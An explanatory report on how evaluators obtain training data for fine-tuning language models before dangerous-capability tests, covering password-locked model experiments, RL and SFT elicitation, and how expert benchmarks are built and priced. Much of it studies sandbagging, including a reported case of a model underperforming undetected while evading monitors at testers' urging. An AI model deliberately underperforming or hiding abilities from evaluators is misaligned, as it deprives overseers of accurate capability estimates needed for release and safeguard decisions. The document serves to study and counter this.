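# Where the training data comes from when fine-tuning AI models to measure expert and hazardous capabilities

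## What is elicitation fine-tuning, and why is its training data scarce?

Elicitation fine-tuning is further training that an evaluator gives an AI model before testing it, to bring out ability that prompting alone may miss. These are mostly large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it and can then answer questions, write code or operate a computer. Before releasing such a model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the test failed to bring it out. Evaluators call the second case under-elicitation, and training the model on the task beforehand makes it less likely.

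That training needs examples. There are plenty for everyday tasks, but very few for work that only a few specialists can do or that is dangerous to write down at all. Where the evaluator gets these examples matters because the test scores feed into a capability estimate, the evaluator's conclusion about what the model can do or could do after plausible further training. A developer may use that estimate to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards.

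### How the training works

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during a very large initial round of training. Fine-tuning adjusts those numbers slightly, using a much smaller set of examples on a narrower subject. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find the error in a laboratory protocol, the numbered instructions for an experiment. The protocol is for measuring the acidity of pond water, and it tells the technician to take the reading before calibrating the meter. A general-purpose model might list this error among a dozen trivial suggestions. After fine-tuning on similar protocols, the same model might point it out immediately.

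In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the evaluator supplies demonstrations, which are examples of a task done well, each containing the request and the full answer or sequence of actions. Here a demonstration would be the pond-water protocol followed by a chemist's answer, which points out the swapped steps and explains that a reading from an uncalibrated meter is unreliable. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the chemist's answer. If x is the protocol and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, SFT lowers the sum over t of −log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}). This trains the model to match the chemist's answer even where it is wrong, so the model learns the chemist's errors too.

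Reinforcement learning (RL) needs the protocols and a scorer, but no demonstrations of the chemist's reasoning. Someone still has to plant the fault in each protocol and record where it is. The model attempts each protocol many times, a small program gives one point to every attempt that names the swapped steps and none to the rest, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The model has to succeed occasionally, because if every attempt in a batch scores zero, training has nothing to reinforce. Developers also use RL on a large scale in ordinary training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits it with teaching the company's models to try different strategies and notice their own mistakes.

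Evaluators often start from a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse requests and that developers keep for internal testing. Anthropic included one in 2026 when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns. If a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, the evaluator learns nothing about its capabilities in that area. A helpful-only version will attempt an answer but may not do it well, so evaluators use task-specific training to improve its performance.

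### Why evaluators train before they test

In guidelines from March 2024, the evaluation organisation METR argued that a test score should represent what a model could do with a plausible amount of further enhancement, because somebody may well supply that enhancement later. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and a thief or employee who gets hold of private weights can do the same. Even if the weights stay secure, thousands of people will try out prompts and tools on a widely used model. METR's other reason is that the developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

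METR also sorts failures by how easy they are to fix. An agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left, has failed for a spurious reason, and a small amount of training data or a better prompt will fix it. An agent that reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept has no such obvious fix. METR asks evaluators to make a good-faith attempt to fix those failures too, using practice tasks separate from the test. Expert training data matters most for the harder failures, since any careful person could write the examples that fix the spurious ones. METR describes its scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation with it.

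Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines capability elicitation as finding the score that represents a model's full capabilities, given an amount of fine-tuning, prompting or extra computing time "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". Shah and colleagues note that a first score can fall far short of this. Researchers improved results on one cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by adding tools, written-out reasoning and other aids. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), likens the gains from elicitation to those from using five to twenty times as much training compute. Neither figure isolates the effect of fine-tuning, which AISI does not list among its techniques.

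*The Elicitation Game* (2025) offers more direct evidence. Researchers trained language models to reveal certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best. This design let the researchers be sure the abilities were there to find, but abilities that stay hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) argues that a developer has a stronger case that a model is safe if a dangerous capability fails to surface even after RL than if only prompting has failed to reveal it.

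Shah and colleagues concede that they do not know how much effort is enough. There is always another way to improve a model's performance on a task, so the work has no natural stopping point. An evaluator could aim to put in more effort than any likely attacker, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources.

Published commitments to elicitation fine-tuning go further than published practice. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice lists fine-tuning among the ways to avoid under-elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to fine-tune models on the capability being tested, and notes that the developer could have specified how much compute it would use. But task-specific fine-tuning hardly appears in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability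 Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of what eight developers reported about their tests. Anthropic and OpenAI reported helpful-only variants, and Google DeepMind reported tools, repeated attempts and prompt engineering. The comparison found no mention of elicitation methods for the other five developers, though companies may do more than they disclose.

### Bounding a person and bounding a model

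"Enough" elicitation is hard to define partly because evaluators use elicitation to answer two different questions, which Josh Clymer separates in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. He argues that a capability evaluation should produce an upper bound, a level of dangerous performance that a model will not exceed in a given deployment. The two questions differ in whose actions could raise the model's performance to that level.

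Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could do with the model by prompting it, building software around it or fine-tuning it. A red team plays the part of the adversary. Clymer imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might try the same thing and are probably each more skilled. The terrorists will therefore probably also fail to extract any capability the contractors could not. This bound becomes less reliable as training methods improve, so Clymer suggests repeating the evaluation from time to time. That helps only while the developer still holds the weights and can act on a bad result.

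For this purpose, the training data should be something the adversary could obtain, which might include published papers, answers from a commercial model or the work of a few paid specialists. Fine-tuning on a classified archive would help the evaluator estimate the risk from a hostile state, but would be much less informative about the risk from an amateur. The Code of Practice sets a similar standard, that developers should match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. Those abilities vary a lot, and AISI lists differences in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. The evaluator therefore has to choose an adversary before choosing the data, as OpenAI did before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, when it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible.

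Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do in deployment, where some input could unlock behaviour that the test never showed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers both concerns by asking what a model can enable an actor, or in some cases itself, to accomplish. The main worry about the model itself is sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms on a test. The data therefore has to be good enough to reveal the most the model can do, even if it costs more than a terrorist could afford.

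This standard is hard to meet. The training tasks must resemble the test closely enough that a model sandbagging on the test would also sandbag in training. Clymer describes a developer who splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between the training set and the test. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other models, and that task is in the test, training won't correct the sandbagging. The demonstrations must also be at least as good as the model's best work, because otherwise a model can imitate them perfectly and still perform below its ability. Imitating people can even make a model worse. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so an agent that learned to work at the human pace might do worse.

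Clymer doubted that the models of the time could sandbag in such a targeted way, and thought that prompting a helpful-only model would be enough as long as developers could show that models lacked this ability. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. The testers had told it to do this, so the result isn't evidence that the model sandbags of its own accord. But developers can no longer skip task-specific training on the grounds that models are incapable of sandbagging this way.

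### Why good examples are hard to get

Few people are skilled enough to write the training data. As a rough guide to the level needed, the Code of Practice lists a PhD or three years of directly relevant work among the indicative qualifications for people who run these evaluations. Writing example answers for a system that already performs near expert level presumably takes at least that much expertise.

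Much of what such people know is also unwritten. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses wet-lab skill (hands-on work with liquids and living samples) as its example of a bottleneck that might stop a novice from making a biological weapon. That skill would hardly be a bottleneck if published protocols conveyed it in full. A technician who can tell at a glance that a culture has gone bad may never have had to explain how, and a written demonstration requires that explanation. How much of this knowledge is hard to write down probably varies by technique.

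Demonstrations are also slow to produce. Redwood Research gives the example of a person who spends a week constructing or checking what an AI agent produces in five minutes. At that rate, a hundred demonstrations would take one specialist about two years. Clymer warns that if a developer can get only a handful, the model may not learn fast enough from them through SFT to bring the ability out.

A large dataset can still have gaps. According to *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026), fine-tuning for a specialised field succeeds only if the data covers the abilities the developer cares about, and developers often discover a gap after they have paid for the training. A medical model, for instance, must give accurate answers, but also use the right clinical terms, warn about contraindications and reason soundly across several specialties. By the same logic, a thousand protocols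 with calibration errors would do little to help a model spot a contaminated sample.

For hazardous tasks, the law may forbid the training examples outright. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material. UK law has made it illegal to create or possess this material in any context, so developers could not directly test whether their models would generate it. Most relied instead on methods that AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* calls indirect and imperfect. The same prohibition would apply to a set of training examples. New legislation is meant to let the government authorise a small number of organisations to test models directly under strict conditions.

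Other hazardous data, meaning data that could help someone cause serious harm if it leaked, may be legal to hold but still risky to store. There is no ethical way to produce some of it. As Shah and colleagues observe, an evaluator cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with AI help to test whether one could succeed, yet only such an attempt would produce a complete demonstration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, and evaluators who cannot pool their work may each have to build a dataset from scratch.

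Evaluators can still get training data from several sources. Human experts can write or record demonstrations for pay. Programs and models can generate synthetic data, including automatically scored tasks that can be used for RL without demonstrations. In distillation, a teacher model writes examples to train the model under test, called the student. Evaluators can also train the model on a proxy task, a safer task that seems to need the same skills as the hazardous one.

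## How many demonstrations are needed, and how good must they be?

One specialist could write ten good demonstrations in a few months, even at a week each, but no evaluator can get thousands from specialists alone. It is hard to find out how many a model needs, because a researcher has to compare what the model does after training with what it was capable of all along, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

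Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability themselves. They trained language models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and to answer like a much weaker model when it did not. They could then enter the password to see what the models could really do. Without using the password, they fine-tuned the models on demonstrations from various sources and measured how much of the ability came back.

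### A hidden ability of known size

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is a reasonable prompt, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who does not know a prompt that brings it out.

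Let 𝒟 be a collection of problems, π_weak the weak model's way of answering them and π_strong the strong model's. The data that locks the model is

D_lock = {(x, y) : x ~ 𝒟, y ~ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : x ~ 𝒟, y ~ π_strong(x)}

Half of the training set pairs a plain problem with the weak model's answer. The other half puts the password before and after the problem and pairs it with the strong model's answer. Supervised fine-tuning on both halves produces a model with both behaviours. For most tasks, the weak model had itself learned from the strong model's answers, so it made a genuine but poor attempt at each problem.

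| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden ability | Weak model it imitates | Best demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining a bug in a program | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Reference critiques by GPT-4 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | The correct answers |

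These demonstrations are close to the best an evaluator could get. The researchers kept only the coding problems GPT-4 could solve, so every coding demonstration was correct. They also used separate problems to lock the model, to train it afterwards and to run the final test.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures the outcome as the share of the gap between weak and strong performance that training closes. If a model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 40% after fine-tuning, its PGR is (40 − 10) / (50 − 10), or 75%.

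### One example or several hundred

On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. According to a co-author's talk, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, eight examples restored most of the performance on MATH. The researchers trained the model on these few examples many times. With one demonstration, they tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes and kept whichever gave the best test score, which slightly inflates the results.

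MMLU needed a few hundred examples. Each answer is a single letter, and choosing one of four letters conveys at most two bits of information. A worked solution to a mathematics problem runs to hundreds of tokens, each of which helps to distinguish a strong solver from a weak one. A model can also memorise short answers more easily without learning anything general. So an evaluator who can get only a few demonstrations should probably ask the specialist for full reasoning, even if the final test is multiple choice.

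Later work on a larger model supports the claim that one example can be enough. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, two of which hid abilities behind a password, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Both locked models came from Llama 3.3 70B, which is ten times the size of the 7B models above. For each test, the investigators picked one transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a problem and trained the model on it repeatedly. This brought out the full hidden ability of both locked models, although the investigators ran out of time to try it on one of them, Oak, during the game and confirmed that result only afterward.

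Fine-tuning brought out more ability than the password did. Oak hid its ability only on a set of hacking puzzles. The password raised its score on them by 13 percentage points, while training on a single transcript raised it by about 35. The password score is therefore a poor estimate of the most a model can do, and some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from correcting ordinary under-elicitation that existed before the model was locked. Models that were not hiding any ability also improved, one of them by 10 points on graduate-level science questions. Because of that improvement, the investigators continued to suspect the model wrongly, while they cleared Oak, which they had not had time to train on the puzzles. They classified only two of the five models correctly. The extra improvement is still useful to someone who wants a capability estimate and does not need to know why the first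 score was low.

Some of the improvement was spurious. Most models went from playing tic-tac-toe poorly to winning almost every game after training on one demonstration, because the opponent always made the same moves and the model could repeat the winning sequence. This is contamination, an overlap between training data and test items that raises scores without raising ability.

Small training sets also give erratic results. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, fine-tuned two password-locked Mistral models on a small number of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. After full fine-tuning, the models averaged 28% and 18%, close to or below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Putting five worked examples in the prompt got them to 58% and 51%. The first model's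 scores after fine-tuning had a spread of about 17 points over five runs. This fits the earlier finding that multiple-choice tasks need hundreds of examples. A low score after one training run on a handful of answers is therefore weak evidence about the model's capability. An evaluator looking for an upper bound could repeat the training several times and take the best run.

### Weak demonstrations and good ones the model cannot copy

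When Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the GPT-4 solutions with ones from Llama 7B, a much weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own level with the password. Adding more Llama 7B demonstrations did not close the gap. Supervised fine-tuning passes on the demonstrator's errors, so a larger dataset only trains the model to imitate a mediocre solver more closely.

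The student probably beat its teacher because of weak-to-strong generalization. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original result from 2023, in which GPT-4, fine-tuned on labels from the far weaker GPT-2, outperformed GPT-2 on a range of language tasks. It may be easier for a strong model to do the task properly than to reproduce all of the weak model's mistakes. Greenblatt and colleagues checked whether performance peaks early in training, after the model has started trying but before it has learned the mistakes, since evaluators could then stop training at that point. They found a peak only on MATH with Llama 7B, and it was small. They concluded that their results weaken what evaluators can infer from tests like Anthropic's of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

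Filtering the weak model's work may help more. *Exploration Hacking* locked Qwen3-14B, then trained it on filtered coding transcripts from the smaller Qwen3-4B. The locked model returned to its normal performance within about 100 training steps. Removing bad transcripts may explain why this worked when training on Llama 7B's answers did not, but the two experiments also used different models, tasks and locks.

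Good demonstrations can also fall short, as the bug-explanation task shows. Training on a few reference critiques improved the locked models a lot, but their scores then levelled off well below what they achieved with the password. This was because the models could not imitate the references well. Errors in the references can't explain the gap, because the researchers graded each answer by its similarity to the reference critique, which made the references perfect by definition. Training on answers from the strong version of the same model instead closed the gap almost completely.

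The reference critiques were off-policy data, meaning the model being trained would have been unlikely to produce them itself. A specialist's write-up of a laboratory procedure could also be off-policy, however accurate it is. Taylor and colleagues expect the problem to affect reasoning models in particular. These models often develop a distinctive way of reasoning, and training them on another model's demonstrations could disrupt it.

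Small gains are hard to interpret because training can partly undo this kind of lock whatever the examples contain. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from the very weak model they already imitated, which should have taught them nothing. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The increase was much smaller than the gain from good demonstrations, and the researchers think it explains only a small part of their results.

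### Demonstrations from the wrong domain

An evaluator may have good examples for one part of a subject but none for the part that matters. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and tested them on the others. On MATH, training on algebra alone restored performance on geometry and number theory as fully as training on everything, and training on one difficulty level restored performance on the rest. Training on one domain of MMLU also generally transferred well to the others, though results varied by domain. Transfer even worked between coding and mathematics in a model that hid both abilities.

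The researchers then gave each domain its own password to try to keep the abilities separate, but training on one domain still unlocked the others. Unlocking was somewhat easier in this test because these models had been locked less thoroughly.

They also tried leaving one domain out when they locked the model, so it was never trained to do badly there. Its poor performance generalised to that domain anyway, and undoing it with demonstrations from that domain took about as many as for a model locked on every domain.

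All of these models did badly on every kind of task, which is probably why training improved their scores so widely. Taylor and colleagues had one model of that kind, code-named Cedar, and training it on a single science transcript raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points. Another model, Oak, underperformed only on the hacking puzzles. Training it on a demonstration of a general reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score. Oak is therefore at least one experimental example of what Clymer worried about, a model that sandbags only on the task missing from the training set, although researchers trained Oak to behave this way.

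Training Oak and Cedar to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either. It nearly eliminated refusals, but scores on most tasks fell. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities with this kind of training, but Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used data much closer to the tests.

A different technique transferred further. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) left the weights alone and set the model's internal activity, while it answered, to a value seen when it was performing honestly. Across eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94 to 101% of the gap, about the same as fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the adjustment. An adjustment found on grade-school science questions also recovered withheld knowledge of hazardous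 subjects, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a proxy task. However, the method needs examples of the model performing honestly, and an evaluator who suspects sandbagging may not have any. An adjustment for models prompted to underperform also failed on models fine-tuned to underperform.

### Scores without demonstrations

Sometimes people can recognise a good answer even though nobody can write one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with reinforcement learning, giving one point for a correct answer and none for an incorrect one. In expert iteration, their simplest method, the locked model attempted 640 problems, a program kept the 64 best attempts, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. They repeated the process with the improved model, for 50 rounds in all.

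This recovered most of the hidden ability on coding and bug explanation. It did much worse on MATH, where the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B, which hardly ever solves a problem. The method needs some correct answers to start from. If the model gets 1% of its attempts right, about six out of 640 are correct, and the program fills the other 58 places in the 64-answer training set with randomly chosen wrong answers. Correct answers now make up about 10% of the training set, so the next round starts from a better position. If no attempt is correct, the program picks 64 wrong answers at random and the model has nothing to learn from. The researchers confirmed this with a model locked to produce random tokens, where RL found no good behaviour to reinforce.

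Mediocre demonstrations were useful here. Fine-tuning first on a few examples from Pythia 7B, which is better than Pythia 1B but still weak, often let RL reach a high score in fewer steps. The demonstrations only had to get the model to succeed sometimes. Stopping this first stage earlier than the scores suggested worked best, perhaps because a model that copies one demonstrator too closely stops trying anything else.

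When GPT-3.5 rated each program on a finer scale, training went slightly faster at first, but code quality eventually declined because the highest-rated program was not always correct. This could be a serious problem for expert tasks, where evaluators often have no automatic test and must rely on ratings alone.

RL also did better in these experiments than it might in practice. The weak models had learned from the strong model's answers, so even their bad attempts resembled good ones, which helped the training. In *Exploration Hacking*, RL failed to recover the ability of the more strongly locked Qwen3-14B, although training on the smaller model's transcripts recovered it fully.

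### How far to trust a locked model

A password lock is a simple rule that researchers have trained into a model, whereas a model that naturally fails to show an ability may do so for more complicated reasons. The locked models were also trained on many examples of good answers, each with a password attached. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this makes the good behaviour unusually salient, so that fine-tuning brings it out more easily than an ability the model has never had reason to show.

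Researchers tested one version of this concern on a toy problem, training small models of 18 million parameters to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Locked models ignored half of the 32 functions and passed the digits through unchanged. Some models learned the task properly before they were locked, while others were trained with the lock from the start. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to recover to the same extent, though they did eventually recover and the total amount of data was still small. Nobody has repeated the comparison on a large language model, where training from scratch would cost far more.

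Results are mixed for models that are harder to unlock. The workshop abstract of *The Elicitation Game* compares ordinary password-locking, which teaches a model to copy a weaker one, with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity. Prompting and steering (adjusting the model's activity as it runs) could recover the ability from both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but not on code generation, especially after circuit-breaking. Combining techniques worked better than using one alone. According to Le and colleagues, the 2025 paper reaches a more negative conclusion, that steering fails and evaluators should fine-tune. Their own method contradicts that conclusion for multiple-choice questions, but it did not restore coherent text in a circuit-broken model. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned two circuit-broken models on a small budget, one reached 58% and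 the other only 29%.

In a post about the password experiments, Roger and Greenblatt considered how a model that was sandbagging on purpose might differ from a password-locked one. It could influence how it generalises from its training, which a password-locked model has no reason to do, so they thought their RL results might be considerably too optimistic. They were more confident about demonstrations, and expected 100 optimal ones to close 95% of the gap on a task as narrow as MATH. That estimate depends on the demonstrations being optimal, meaning close to how the model itself would do the task at its best, and they acknowledge that such demonstrations may be very hard to make.

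They were less sure about innocent under-elicitation, which is the more common concern for evaluators of expert skills. A model that isn't hiding its capabilities might generalise very widely from a few good examples. But its best answers may be much less salient than those of a model trained to give them when the prompt contains a password.

The model may also lack part of the ability, in which case the training has to teach it. Several recent papers try to distinguish teaching from elicitation by measuring how much a model takes from its training data. *Bits That Count* reports that if the ability is already there, a few bits of information in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that the required change to the model can also be small. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen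 parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish elicitation from teaching. It uses excess description length, the amount of information in the training data that the model absorbs and can apply to new problems. In elicitation, each additional example contributes less than the one before, and the total is small compared with the improvement. In teaching, the contribution per example may rise for a while as the model builds a new skill, and the total is large. If a model's scores are still climbing after several hundred demonstrations, an evaluator has some reason to think that the model is learning the task and that a bigger dataset would produce a higher capability estimate.

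The boundary between teaching and elicitation also depends on the model's earlier training. If a model is first trained on related tasks, fine-tuning that would have looked like teaching can look like elicitation. A model that already understands ordinary laboratory work well may therefore need only a few demonstrations of an expert procedure, whereas its predecessor would have had to learn most of the procedure from the data.

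## How do evaluators get demonstrations from human experts?

If a model already has most of an ability, a few correct and complete demonstrations may be enough to bring it out, so an evaluator could need only a handful of specialists. Developers publish more about how experts write their tests than about how experts write their training data. The two jobs are similar, though, because a test question with a full worked answer can also serve as a demonstration.

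### Writing, checking and discarding

The evaluator first has to define the skill that experts will demonstrate. For *LifeSciBench* (2026), OpenAI's set of 750 life-science test tasks, Liu, Ho and colleagues asked working scientists which kinds of work they do most often. They grouped the replies into seven categories, including designing experiments and interpreting evidence, and designed the tasks around those categories. Without such a plan, experts may write about whatever they know best and leave other areas uncovered.

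The evaluator then has to recruit experts. Liu and colleagues had 173 writers, each with a PhD and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, needed a narrower group for its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical problems in virology labs. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, such a project is hard to explain in a cold email, and talking to dozens of virologists at a conference attracted much more interest. For hazardous subjects, the evaluator also has to decide whom to trust with the material.

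Each expert then writes a task and its answer, ideally based on a problem they have dealt with themselves. Liu and colleagues also had the experts write a rubric for each task, with an average of 25 criteria that earn or lose points. Each criterion covers a single claim or decision, so that a grader can check it from the answer alone.

Other experts check the result. Reviewers for LifeSciBench verified the facts, made sure that each task needed more than memory, and looked for rubric items that the question hadn't asked for. If a task had no verifiable answer, at least 90% of the experts had to agree on one. The accepted tasks went through an average of six rounds of automated review and at least two rounds with experts. Then 453 scientists who had not written any of the tasks rated them, and 96.5% agreed that the tasks rested on suitable evidence or consensus. An expert can approve of a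 plausible answer without being able to produce it, so this agreement is weaker support than it sounds. A stricter check is to have a second expert solve the task without seeing the answer.

The evaluator then fixes or discards whatever fails. SecureBio kept 322 of more than 500 questions, and OpenAI kept 52 of more than 100 laboratory protocols for the TroubleshootingBench test. At those rates, an evaluator who wants 50 good demonstrations would probably need to commission 80 to 100.

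The last step is to separate training items from test items. If an expert writes three questions about one protocol, all three should go in the same set, because a model that trains on one question has already seen the protocol behind the other two. Splitting by author would be stricter, since a writer may favour certain kinds of mistake.

Even careful experts can write unrealistic tasks. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) notes that the changes an expert invents for a protocol may differ from those scientists make in real work. *K-Bench* (2026) describes how Benchling, the company behind BenchBench-Protocol, avoided this by drawing its tasks from edits that scientists had made to published protocols. An edit shows what the scientist changed but probably not why, so an expert might still have to add the reasoning before the edit could serve as a demonstration.

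### What the expert hands over

An expert can supply anything from one line to a week's worth of notes. In the pond-water protocol from earlier, the technician takes the reading before calibrating the meter.

An answer key would only name the two swapped steps. That is enough to score a model's attempts in RL, but it contains little for the model to learn from in SFT, which is why the password-locked models needed so many multiple-choice answers.

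In an explained answer, the expert also says that a reading from an uncalibrated meter is unreliable, and perhaps how they ruled out the other steps. SFT can teach this reasoning. But an expert who writes the explanation after finding the fault may leave out their wrong guesses, so the model could get better at justifying a conclusion than at reaching one.

A full record of an expert's work includes their wrong guesses. A record for training an AI agent would list, in order, every file the expert opened, every command they ran and every result they checked. It can teach a model when to test an idea and how to recover from a bad one, which matters most in long tasks. But a full record takes the longest to produce, and it leaves out some of the manual skill in laboratory work.

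A rubric can be useful for training even though it contains no answer to imitate. One LifeSciBench task asks for an analysis of a cervical cancer sample. Its rubric gives ten points for noticing that the sample has no distinct cluster of immune cells, and three for adding that one type of immunotherapy may therefore work less well. A model can learn from those points through RL if it occasionally earns some of them.

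### TroubleshootingBench, GPQA and the virology test

To build TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked biologists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience to write up protocols that they had used themselves and that could not be found online (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Experts who started from a published protocol had to change several steps significantly. For each protocol, the expert wrote three short-answer questions, each about a mistake someone might make and what would go wrong as a result. The mistakes concern physical technique that a written protocol may barely describe, such as how a technician breaks up a tissue sample.

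After the experts checked the submissions, the researchers selected 52 protocols with 156 questions. Twelve other PhD biologists answered one question per protocol to set a human baseline. OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as its threshold.

TroubleshootingBench is a test set, but the same instructions would also work for collecting training data. The protocol and the failed result would become the request, and the expert's diagnosis would become the answer, though for SFT the evaluator would want a longer answer. Developers sometimes train on test questions. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, Wallace and colleagues included biology questions from GPQA, which many developers use as a test, alongside material that OpenAI had created with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

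Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the GPQA questions to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, even with web access and more than 30 minutes spent per question. Random guessing would get 25% right, and experts in the subject got 65%.

| | GPQA | VCT | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
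| What experts wrote | Multiple-choice science questions | Lab problems, most with an image | Unpublished protocols with three questions each |
| What remained | 448 questions, 198 of them in the hardest subset | 322 of more than 500 questions | 52 of more than 100 protocols |
| Check by other experts | Two experts answer each question | Double-blind review and editing | Independent review |
| Check that the web is no help | Three non-experts try each question | Non-experts try the questions | Protocols must not be online |
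| Expert score | 65% on average | 22.1% on average | 36.4% at the 80th percentile |

Expert checkers agreed with GPQA's answer keys on 65% of questions, and some of the keys may be wrong, since either the checker or the writer could be mistaken when they disagree. The checkers acknowledged their own mistake in about a quarter of the disagreements, which raises agreement to 74% and leaves up to 26% of the collected questions possibly faulty. Wrong answer keys lower the highest meaningful score on a test, and in SFT data they would teach the model wrong answers. The Diamond subset of 198 questions is more reliable because it includes only questions that both experts got right, or that one got right and the other missed through a clear mistake.

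The virologists' 22.1% looks much worse, but the formats differ. OpenAI explains in its report on GPT-5.6 that an answer to one of SecureBio's questions earns credit only if it selects every true statement, and no false ones, from a list of four to ten. However, the 36 virologists who set the baseline had an advantage, because they answered questions in their own areas. SecureBio interprets the result to mean that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying what experts as a group would agree on. If so, colleagues reviewing a single virologist's demonstrations would reject many of them, and an evaluator who skips the review to save money will train the model on a lot of disputed answers.

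Checking accounts for most of the cost. GPQA cost about $120,000, excluding the salary of the researcher who ran it, and the experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Each question took about 30 minutes to write and 90 minutes to check: 15 minutes for each of two experts and 20 for each of three non-experts. Dividing the total cost by the number of Diamond questions gives about $600 per question.

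SecureBio's account of the VCT doesn't include the cost of its questions. They were probably more expensive, because they came from the writers' own lab experience, often needed an image, and were edited as well as reviewed. SecureBio counts 68 contributors, while AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* credits 57 virologists.

### Who writes expert data, and for how much?

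AI developers now buy expert writing on a large scale. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's 2026 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them").

Pay for experts varies widely. The top of the range is the $400 an hour for lawyers in the title of PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median ran from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. Laboratory biologists, whom an evaluator of biological risks needs most, seem to be paid less than other specialists. Gadallon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* quotes Mercor listings that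 offered $60 to $80 an hour for biology PhDs with wet-lab experience and $200 for physicians. All of these are advertised rates, which may differ from what people earn.

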